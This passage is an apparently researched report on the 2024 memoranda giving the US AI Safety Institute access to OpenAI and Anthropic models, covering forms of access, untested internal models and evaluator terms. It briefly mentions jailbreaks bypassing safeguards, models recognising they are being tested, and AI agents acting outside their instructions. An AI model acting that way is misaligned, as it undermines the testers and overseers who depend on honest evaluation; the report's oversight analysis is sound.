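# The August 2024 Memoranda Between the US AI Safety Institute and OpenAI and Anthropic: Terms, Legal Force and Later History

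## The US institute and its position before the agreements, 2023 to mid-2024

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small federal office, announced that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and another with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of what the parties intend to do together, usually written so that no court will enforce it. According to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for giving the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The parties do not appear to have published either text.

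### NIST and the new institute

The institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Commerce Department agency that maintains the country's standards of measurement and writes technical guidance for industry on subjects from manufacturing to cybersecurity. In testimony, NIST has called itself a "non-regulatory agency" and a partner of industry, and IEEE's *NIST*, a reference page by the engineers' professional society, notes that it does not regulate industries or enforce mandatory standards. Companies follow its guidance because customers expect it or because they find it useful. NIST's main work on AI before the institute existed, the AI Risk Management Framework, was also voluntary.

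President Biden expanded NIST's role in AI policy on 30 October 2023 by signing *Executive Order 14110*. Section 4.1 gave the agency 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely and to start work on benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST also had to write guidelines to enable developers to conduct red-teaming, which the order defined as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in collaboration with its developer. Section 4.1 did not direct NIST to test companies' unreleased models itself.

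In the same week as the executive order, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The institute would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could study emerging risks. Its plans were more specific by 31 July 2024, when Elizabeth Kelly, its first director and previously one of the main drafters of the order, described them at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She divided the work into testing, guidance and research, and by testing she meant that her own staff would evaluate new models before deployment (transcript in CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024).

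The institute had skilled technical people for this work, but few of them. In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano its head of AI safety (Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Christiano is one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method most leading developers use to train models on people's judgments of their answers. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (CSIS, 2024) put the staff of the more established national institutes at roughly 20 to 30 each, but gave no separate figure for the American one.

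The institute was also short of money. Congress provided $10 million in initial funding for fiscal year 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, while the British institute had about £50 million ($65 million) a year. The White House asked for an increase of $47.7 million for 2025, to cover the institute and other AI research, standards and testing. NIST could not make up the difference. Taylor (2024), in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*, reported that the agency had frozen hiring and cut back programs after Congress reduced its budget, and that the Republican chair of the House Science Committee feared the new AI duties would distract it from its core work. Kelly told TIME (*Elizabeth Kelly*, 2024) that she had the resources she needed, but that senators of both parties had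 told her the $10 million "should have been 100 million".

Two dozen specialists can still learn a good deal about a handful of models a year, provided that somebody gives them the models.

### What the government already received

Three arrangements from 2023 and early 2024 gave the government information about advanced models, or were meant to. Officials sometimes confused them with one another.

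On 21 July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, which ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to red-team their major new models, both internally and externally, for risks that included help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. They agreed to publish reports on each significant release, including the safety evaluations they had conducted. They also agreed to "work toward" sharing information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests).

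Outside testing under these commitments meant testing by people the company chose. The text mentions "independent domain experts" but no government tester; the institute did not yet exist. In July 2023 the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compared new models with the company's own most advanced model, so that a developer behind the frontier would also have something to test.

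Kelly described the commitments more broadly at the July 2024 event, saying that the institute had "commitments from all of the leading frontier model developers" to work with it on tests. When her interviewer, Gregory Allen, suggested that the companies had asked for independent government testing, she replied that this was part of the White House and G7 commitments. The published White House text does not go that far. Companies may have given the institute private assurances, and a promise of external testing could reasonably extend to a government tester once one existed. But the institute would have had little reason to negotiate separate access agreements a year later if the 2023 commitments had already secured that access.

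The second arrangement was compulsory. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the Commerce Department. These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

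Companies above the threshold had to report on:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs), and how they secured them
- how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

This went further than the voluntary commitments because a company could not decline. It required companies to give the government documents describing their own tests, so a developer could comply in full without any official using the model. Until NIST issued its guidance, the order required only the results of whatever relevant testing the company had carried out.

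The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, ran the reporting scheme, and the reports did not go to the institute. By January 2024 the government had begun to compel reports, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) describes a mandatory survey that the bureau sent to companies it had identified, and a permanent regulation that was proposed only on 9 September 2024, after the memoranda. President Trump rescinded the whole order on 20 January 2025. Kelly said in July 2024 that the government would keep the reports confidential and that the institute and the bureau worked closely together, but she did not say whether her staff could read the reports.

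The computing threshold suited the institute badly in any case. Kelly said that most models then on the market had taken around 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the reporting level. She was interested in models that showed a substantial increase in capabilities, whatever their size, and gave Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o as examples of smaller models that had improved. A developer could therefore produce a model the institute wanted to examine without having to report it to the government.

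The third arrangement was the institute's research consortium. NIST (2023) called for members the day after the institute was announced, and the consortium began work in February 2024. By July it had 280 members from companies, universities and civil society, including the leading developers. Members joined by signing a research contract with NIST. CSIS lists nine areas to which they were to contribute, including benchmarks for evaluating capabilities, good practice in red-teaming and testing environments. These contributions concerned testing methods, and a developer could take part in every working group without giving anyone access to its next model.

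### Forms of access to a model

The institute lacked the chance to examine a model directly. Access can mean several things, and how much a tester can find out depends heavily on what the developer provides.

The weakest form of access is the ordinary interface, where the tester sends prompts and reads the replies as a paying customer would. This shows what the product refuses and whether a "jailbreak", a prompt written to get round the safeguards, succeeds. This access alone can produce useful findings. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes tests on publicly available models whose safeguards gave way to even basic jailbreaks. By then, the institute had also tested one frontier model before deployment.

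Refusals make test results hard to interpret. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about attacking computer networks, and the model declines 90 and answers the other 10 correctly. The score of 10% might mean that the model has little capability in this area, or that it is highly capable and its safeguards work. A tester using the ordinary interface often cannot tell which.

Testing a version with the safeguards reduced or removed can show whether a model has dangerous knowledge. If that version answers 75 of the test questions correctly, the model has the knowledge and only the safeguards keep users from getting it, whereas a score of 12 suggests it has little. Safeguards can fail, and someone who steals a model can remove them. Executive Order 14110 reflected the same reasoning by counting a model as dual-use even if its developer supplied it with safeguards. But testing this version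 cannot show how well the public product's safeguards work, so a full assessment requires testing both.

Testers can also learn from the model's written reasoning and the developer's internal documents. Some models, of a kind OpenAI first released in September 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can hide those steps from customers. A tester who sees them can tell whether the model came close to a correct answer or lacked the necessary knowledge, and may notice signs that it has identified the task as a test. The steps are an imperfect guide because they do not always match the process that produced the answer. Training records may show that the test questions were in the training data, which would inflate the model's score, and the tester can check the developer's own results.

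The strongest form of access is possession of the model's weights. A tester who holds them can run the model on government computers, where the company cannot see the questions, which is useful when the questions are classified. The tester can also train the model further on specialised material to estimate what a capable attacker might get out of it, study its internal computations, and repeat experiments long after the company has withdrawn the product. Developers had more reason to refuse this form of access than any of the other three. It requires expensive hardware and very good security, because every additional copy of the weights is another that could be stolen. It also fits poorly with the companies' 2023 commitments to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs required it.

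### A mandate without the power to demand

In mid-2024 the institute could use any released model through its ordinary interface, but it needed the developer's consent for further access or to examine a model before release. Kelly said in July that the institute was "not a regulatory organization", and she regarded this as a strength that let it move quickly and work across government. She also thought that companies had good reason to cooperate, since a serious accident would set back the whole industry. In return, the institute could offer them expertise that few private testers could match. It could draw on the defense and intelligence agencies for knowledge of cyberattacks, and on the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services for knowledge of biological risks.

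Companies had these reasons to agree, but the institute could not delay a release and had no remedy if a company refused or offered only weak access a few days before launch. Congress had funded the institute but had not formally authorized it in statute, and in July a group of leading AI companies wrote to lawmakers asking them to do so. Pre-deployment testing had not begun when Kelly spoke at the end of that month, though she expected it to start within the year. In August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company was working with the institute on an agreement to provide early access to its next foundation model.

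## What the memoranda promised in August 2024

Shortly before Altman's statement about early access, five senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, had asked him for something very similar. In a letter of 22 July 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024), they asked him twelve questions about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. In the ninth, they asked whether OpenAI would commit to making its "next foundation model" available to government agencies for "pre-deployment testing, review, analysis, and assessment".

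OpenAI had reason to want a reassuring answer. Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who helped lead its long-term safety team, had both resigned, and Leike had said publicly that the company was putting products ahead of safety. In June, current and former researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published an open letter warning that leading companies had "only weak obligations" to share information with governments and probably would not volunteer it (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

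Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the senators with assurances about safety research and former employees' freedom to criticize the company. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reports that in the post on X that followed, Altman called the model "our next foundation model". The senators had used the same phrase, which suggests that he had their question in mind. But they wanted agencies to review and assess the model, while he wanted the two sides to use the access to "push forward the science of AI evaluations", which testers could do without judging whether the model was fit for release.

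He was also describing a deal that the two sides had not yet finalized. Some of the press missed this. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, for example, reported the access as already under way. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* was more skeptical and discussed the deal as a possible move to regain trust.

How Anthropic came to its agreement is less clear. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and passed the results to the US institute, with which it had a separate memorandum. The US institute had therefore seen results from at least one pre-release test before it had its own agreement with any developer.

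### The California bill and "the national level"

NIST announced the two memoranda on Thursday 29 August, the same week California's legislature passed the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047). Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, reported that the Assembly passed the bill on the Wednesday and the Senate approved it on the Thursday. The bill required safety and security protocols against critical harms, such as those from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The state's attorney general and a new Board of Frontier Models would enforce them, with penalties for violations. Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to decide, and he vetoed the bill, as a later California State Senate press release confirms.

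OpenAI opposed the bill, whereas Anthropic had said that its benefits probably outweighed its risks. In a letter on 21 August to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that regulation of frontier models should be "shaped and implemented at the federal level". Kwon, who signed the letter, named the US institute among the federal bodies with the expertise to manage the risks of such models, and warned that states would compete with them for scarce talent. He added that OpenAI had endorsed a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, that would give the institute congressional backing. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

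Altman's post on the day of the announcement attracted attention, and SC Media quoted it in full. He wrote that he was happy to have an agreement for "pre-release testing of our future models" and added, "we think it's important that this happens at the national level".

Several commentators thought the second remark was about California. Jackson called it a "sly dig" at SB 1047, and GZERO Media's *The Feds vs. California* read it as an implied rebuke to the state. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) did not discuss the remark in its opening report, but it also discussed the agreements alongside the push for regulation and the California bill.

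The commentators were probably right, because OpenAI had sent its letter to Wiener only eight days before Altman's statement, making much the same argument and using the same institute as an example. But Altman mentioned neither California nor regulation, and the "this" in his sentence most naturally refers to testing models before release. A year later, in a letter to California about its AI policy, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they had a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency, which would let a voluntary federal agreement substitute for state rules. The letter is only indirect evidence of what Altman meant in 2024, and the company's position has since changed. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane wrote approvingly of state safety laws as steps toward a national standard.

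This reading fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic. Anthropic signed the same kind of memorandum while leaning toward the state bill, so a developer could evidently want both.

Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, told GZERO Media that the agreements were "a very standard response to expected regulation" and that it was hard to know how voluntary such things were. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a libertarian think tank, told the outlet he found it troubling that the government and the providers of a transformative technology were making private arrangements when nobody outside knew what access the government would get.

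### The wording of the announcement

Ball's complaint still holds for the original texts, and NIST's announcement remains the main official source for what they contained. NIST updated the web page on 4 February 2025, after the change of administration, but its email bulletin from the day of the announcement has the same sentences about access and research, so the most important wording is original.

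According to NIST, each memorandum "establishes the framework for the U.S. AI Safety Institute to receive access" to the company's models. NIST did not write that OpenAI or Anthropic "will provide" anything. A framework can be a firm schedule for handing over models, or a set of ground rules on confidentiality, contacts and security under which the parties negotiate access separately for each model. The memoranda may contain a stronger promise than the announcement does. But NIST quoted no duty to deliver models, and it would have had some reason to mention one, since it was presenting the agreements as the first of their kind.

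The institute was to receive access to "major new models". This is broader than the single model Altman had described at the start of the month, and it suggests a continuing arrangement. It also leaves out minor updates and, presumably, products built on an existing model. NIST did not say who would decide whether a model was major. The July 2023 commitments had at least named existing models for comparison, and Executive Order 14110 had set a computing threshold.

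NIST said the institute would have access to models "prior to and following their public release." Before release, its staff could find problems while the company still had time to fix them. After release, they could test the finished product with its final safeguards and test it again as the company changed it. But access after release gave the institute something new only if it went beyond the ordinary interface, for example to a version with fewer safeguards. NIST did not say whether it did, or how long before release access would begin.

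NIST said the agreements "will enable collaborative research" on how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and on methods to mitigate those risks. That wording does not commit either side to a particular project, number of staff or amount of computing time. Because the research concerns methods, a team might spend months developing a good test of a model's skill at cyberattacks and publish it without reaching a view on whether that model was too dangerous to release.

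Only the announcement's sentence on feedback gives one party a definite task. The US institute "plans to provide feedback" to both companies on potential safety improvements to their models, "in close collaboration" with the British institute. NIST introduced this with "Additionally" and called it a plan, so it is unclear whether it comes from the memoranda or only describes what the institute intended to do with its access. NIST did not say that the companies had agreed to act on the feedback or respond to it, or that the public would see any of it.

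NIST also referred to "evaluations conducted pursuant to these agreements", the clearest official sign that the institute expected to test models itself. It said the evaluations would cover "a range of risk areas", which it did not name, and would build on Executive Order 14110 and the companies' voluntary commitments.

### The parties' statements

The officials and executives who commented on the agreements described them differently. Kelly was cautious. In the statement NIST published with the announcement, she looked forward to "beginning our technical collaborations" and called the agreements "just the start", though an important milestone. She did not mention access to models.

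Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, claimed more in an emailed statement that FedScoop and others carried. He said that the collaboration drew on the institute's expertise to "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". He used the present tense, although by Kelly's account the work had not begun, and he spoke of testing, whereas NIST's main sentence provides only for access. He also dropped the word "major". His wording is looser than NIST's in one respect, because it would cover a test done after a company had released a model to a small group of customers but before it deployed the model widely. He may have had the British precedent in mind, because he said in a post on X, which Jackson quoted, that the work would build on the earlier test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

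OpenAI's two statements made different promises. Altman's "pre-release testing of our future models" went further than the announcement by covering testing and setting no limit on which models count, but it omitted access after release. Kwon promised much less. He told Jackson that OpenAI strongly supported the institute's mission and looked forward to working together "to inform safety best practices and standards". He did not mention early access or testing any OpenAI model. He used the word "framework" in a different sense, hoping that the joint work would offer one "that the rest of the world can build on".

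| Speaker | What the statement adds to NIST's wording | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | The joint work had yet to begin | Access to models |
| Clark | "Rigorous" testing, of "our models" generally | Access after release |
| Altman | Testing, of "future models" generally | Access after release |
| Kwon | An aim of influencing standards, including abroad | Access and the testing of OpenAI's own models |

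Kwon and Altman spoke for the same company about the same news, so the stronger of their statements is weak evidence of what the memorandum required. Clark and Altman were both addressing people who wanted to hear about testing, and neither quoted a clause. But both publicly told people to expect tests before release, which made it harder for either company to offer the institute nothing.

Much of the press coverage went further than NIST had. Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* reported that the companies "will give" the government early access, and GZERO Media said they had agreed to share new models so that officials could test them. The headline on Jackson's article described the companies as "handing over" frontier models, which could suggest that the institute would hold the weights, although neither NIST nor the companies had said so. Jackson added that the memoranda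 were not legally binding. FedScoop was more careful, reporting that the agreements went deeper than the White House commitments because they allowed the government to review models, which is a fair comparison based on the published wording.

### Whether the texts are public

Neither memorandum is public. NIST did not attach them to its announcement, and no copy appears to have been released since through a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request, a court case or Congress. A copy could still be unnoticed in a court docket or a company's securities filings.

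The closest information requests sought other records. In March 2025 the legal advocacy group Alliance Defending Freedom asked NIST for the institute's documents containing words such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias" (ADF, 2025). The request did not name the memoranda and would have covered them only if they contained one of those words. In August 2026 another advocacy group, Protect Democracy, asked four agencies, not including NIST, for the text, participants and legal basis of a newer voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release (*Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026). It did not ask for the 2024 memoranda. The group sued on 1 September, and its *Complaint* (2026) covers the same records.

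FOIA can make agreements of this general kind public. The Intercept (2026) sued and obtained more than 400 pages of documents about the US military's contracts with Anthropic and its main competitors. Governments can also publish such texts unprompted, as the UK government did with its own memorandum with OpenAI in 2025. A clause in that memorandum states that it is voluntary and not legally binding.

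A request made now might produce a different document from the one the parties signed in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) says that the parties to the agency's earlier partnerships have renegotiated them. A spokesperson confirmed that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI now "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST gave more detail in 2026 than it had in 2024, including that its agreements supported testing in classified environments, but the original memoranda may have had no such terms.

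## What the memoranda left unspecified

Before a developer gives a model to an outside tester, the two have to agree on which models the tester will see, how early and in what form, and who pays for the computing. They also have to agree on how the results can be published and shared within government, whether a release must wait for the results, what the company does if they are bad, and when the arrangement ends. NIST's August 2024 announcement settled none of these terms, though the memoranda themselves may have done so privately. NIST's May 2026 account of the renegotiated agreements gives some of them, but only for the versions in force by then.

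### "Major new models"

NIST left "major" undefined, and at least three readings are reasonable. A major model could be one that the company launches under a new name as a leading product, one that it trained from scratch, or one that can do much more than the company's earlier models. Kelly had leaned toward the third reading a month before, but the companies had not yet signed anything, and she was describing what her institute wanted to see.

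The phrase "public release" is also ambiguous. NIST may have used it only to describe the timing of access, or to limit the arrangement to models the company intended to release.

Suppose that a developer sells a general-purpose model called Alpha 4, and that over the next year it makes four more models:

- Alpha 5, a flagship trained from scratch and sold to everyone
- an upgraded Alpha 4, sold under the old name, whose score on a test of finding software flaws has risen from 30% to 65%
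- a newly trained model, better than Alpha 5, that only the company's own researchers use
- a version of Alpha 5 with extra training in biology, for a dozen drug companies.

| Model | Major by name and launch? | Major by training from scratch? | Major by capability? | Public release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if clearly better than Alpha 4 | Yes |
| Upgraded Alpha 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
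| Internal model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biology version | Doubtful | No | Yes, in biology | Doubtful |

Only the flagship is clearly a major new model. The developer could call the upgrade a minor update and send the institute nothing, even though the model's skill at a task useful to attackers has more than doubled. Anthropic took a broader view at least once, since the institute's first published test, in November 2024, was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that kept its old name.

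The government's specialists might be more interested in the biology version than in the flagship, but selling it to a dozen companies is hardly a public release. The developer could also make that sale without any testing and still keep Clark's promise of testing before "widespread deployment."

Reading "major" by capability fits the institute's purpose best, since it covers all four models. But someone has to test a model to know whether it is much more capable than the last one, and at that stage only the developer has it. Unless the developer agreed to run particular tests and report the scores, it would still decide which models to mention.

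### A model used only inside the company

The internal model is the hardest of the four to classify. If the memoranda cover only models intended for release, the institute has no claim to see it. Otherwise the institute could ask for it at any time, since an unreleased model is always "prior to" release. NIST reported in May 2026 that the institute had evaluated state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. These may have been products awaiting launch, and NIST did not say whether any developer had shared a model meant only for its own use.

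This case matters most to people tracking how AI speeds up AI research. A developer can use a model to write training code and run experiments as soon as it works, months before customers see it, and may be far along in building the next model by the time the current one goes on sale. If testing depends on a launch, the government may learn what a model can do only after it has helped to build its successor. In January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, made the broader argument in a post titled *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage the risks.

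METR staff later spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

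Both figures are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one, and the benchmark estimate behind its conclusion fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

Even so, a doubled pace would make the timing of tests much more important. Suppose that a company working at that pace uses a new model internally for fourteen weeks before launch and gives government testers access for the last two. When testing starts, the company has already used the model for twelve weeks and made about as much progress as once took twenty-four.

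In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

None of this shows how much AI was helping Anthropic or OpenAI in August 2024, when leaving out internal models would have been easier to excuse. But companies can share such models when they choose to. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

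### Time, access and computing

NIST did not specify how many days before release the institute would get access to a model. A company that gave access the evening before launch would have satisfied the wording of the announcement. Testers need time to connect a model to their own tools, run the tasks, repeat those that failed for technical reasons and read the results. The developer then needs time to fix any problems they find. The federal review created in 2026 has a 30-day window.

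A developer may keep training a model and adjusting its safeguards until shortly before launch, so testers who begin six weeks ahead may examine a model quite different from the one released. If they wait for the final version, they may have only three days. A careful agreement would give them an early version for the long tests and the final version to check the safeguards.

The memoranda also do not specify the form of access, which could range from the ordinary interface to the model's weights. NIST wrote in May 2026 that developers "frequently" provided versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but this does not show that the institute was entitled to such versions, in 2024 or later.

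EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports another gap, raised by Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She said that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software that turns it into an agent able to carry out tasks. Better software of this kind could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The institute could therefore examine a model thoroughly and still underestimate the product, unless the company also supplied the rest of the system.

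NIST did not say who would pay for the computing. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, and the testers run each one ten times because the model's answers vary. At $5 per run, one round costs $10,000, and repeating it on a version without safeguards costs another $10,000. An institute with $10 million could afford that for a handful of models, but long tasks for agents can cost much more per run, and Solaiman said that assessing a complete agent remained expensive. The company could supply the computing free, but it could then limit the testing by capping the number of runs, without refusing anything outright.

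### What happens to the findings

Outsiders also cannot tell whether the institute had a right to publish its results or needed the company's consent each time. The American and British institutes published joint reports on two models before the end of 2024, so the memoranda cannot have ruled out publication altogether. A consent requirement would matter most for results that embarrassed the company.

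The only other government body NIST named in 2024 was the British institute, as a partner in giving feedback. British staff would presumably have needed to see at least some of the results to do that. NIST named no other American agency, though Kelly had spoken of drawing on their expertise. By May 2026, evaluators from across the government could take part in tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, regularly gave feedback.

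A developer might welcome nuclear specialists from the Department of Energy but object if the same results reached an agency that regulated it or was negotiating a contract with it. Sharing also creates a security problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns, in discussing the 2026 review, that concentrating sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

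NIST did not say that a release would wait for the institute's findings, so a company could launch before testing was finished without breaking any promise in the announcement. NIST also did not say what a company had to do about a bad finding, such as cancel the launch, reply in writing, explain what it had changed, or let the institute repeat the test. In 2026, NIST still called the product improvements that followed from its work "voluntary".

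NIST gave no end date for the memoranda and no notice period for leaving them. The partnerships continued in some form until the parties renegotiated them, but this does not show whether the original memoranda were about to expire or whether either side could have withdrawn at any time.

### For and against loose wording

There were good reasons to leave much of this open. The institute was small, and negotiating detailed clauses with two companies' lawyers could easily have continued past the next launches. Without them, the first results were published within three months.

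It was also unclear what more detailed clauses should say. A list of access rights drawn up in August might well have omitted the hidden reasoning steps of the models OpenAI began releasing in September. The science is still immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote that there were no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. NIST presented loose terms as an advantage in 2026, when it said that its agreements had the "flexibility" to respond quickly to advances in AI.

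The unspecified terms benefited the companies more than the institute. Because the institute depended on a company's consent, the company could decide any open term anew at each launch. One developer might give the institute five weeks with a version that had no safeguards, while another might give it three days with the ordinary interface. Both could then truthfully tell customers that the US government had tested the model before release. Ruberry (2026) reported a plainer case of the same problem in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September 2026.

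In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service criticized the agreements for not providing for public transparency about testing and for not including every frontier company. On transparency, its briefing quotes NIST's announcement but no clause from the memoranda, so that criticism is probably based on the public record rather than the texts. It is still fair, because a promise of transparency would be of little use if the public could not see it.

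The criticism about coverage is correct but has little to do with vagueness. More precise memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic still could not have obliged Google or Meta to hand over anything. Strict terms might even have worsened coverage by burdening the two companies that volunteered and giving their competitors a reason to stay out.

Secrecy is harder to defend than flexibility, because a short, flexible text is as easy to publish as a long, strict one. Cotra also argued that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment, which means that an immature science is a reason to publish more. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, an article about the unpublished 2026 review, argued that if outside experts could read the government's rules, they could improve them and help check that people followed them. Both arguments apply to the memoranda.

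Flexibility is also easier to justify for some terms than for others. The meaning of "major" and the form of access depended on how the technology developed, but in 2024 the institute could have drafted a minimum notice period, a right to publish, a duty to respond to findings and an end date without knowing anything about future models. If the memoranda lack these terms, the more likely explanation is that the companies would not agree to them, or that the institute did not want to spend time or risk goodwill asking for them.

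### The terms Anthropic published for METR

Two years later, Anthropic published terms of this kind on its website for a private evaluator, METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company said it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. It explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let outsiders see the material and report their conclusions.

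Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only within categories defined in advance, though EconoTimes notes that the company decides what falls within them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, communications protected by attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

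The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic does not pay METR for the work and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. For the assessment that METR published in November, Anthropic gave METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data. Critics still see a possible conflict of interest in the wider arrangement and want stronger government regulation.

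Some redactions have been broad. METR disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment, and that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR started this work in August, two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, so an earlier agreement may have governed it.

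A company's formal rights over a review do not by themselves show how it will use them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, yet the company redacted nothing. They based their review on a single internal report, whereas the November team had seen far more information that would be useful to a competitor. Deeper access is likely to produce more disputes over publication, so an agreement that provides it needs clear rules more.

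METR's assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much was missing. If a company had asked the US institute to leave something out of a report under the 2024 memoranda, the public could not have known from any published rule whether the institute was allowed to disclose the omission.

The comparison has limits. A government tester may handle classified material that a nonprofit never sees, and Anthropic, which published its terms in October 2026 after a run of incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their instructions, might not have accepted them in 2024. Still, publishing them showed that a developer can state the main terms of deep access without giving away its secrets. Anthropic has also set a target of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access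 and independence.

Published terms also let outsiders notice when a company falls short of a pledge. Altman pledged in September 2026 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's employee-level access for evaluators, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the agreements with the pledge and concluded that they were welcome but did not meet it. Outsiders could not make the same comparison for the 2024 memoranda.

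## Why the memoranda do not bind, and what held the parties to them

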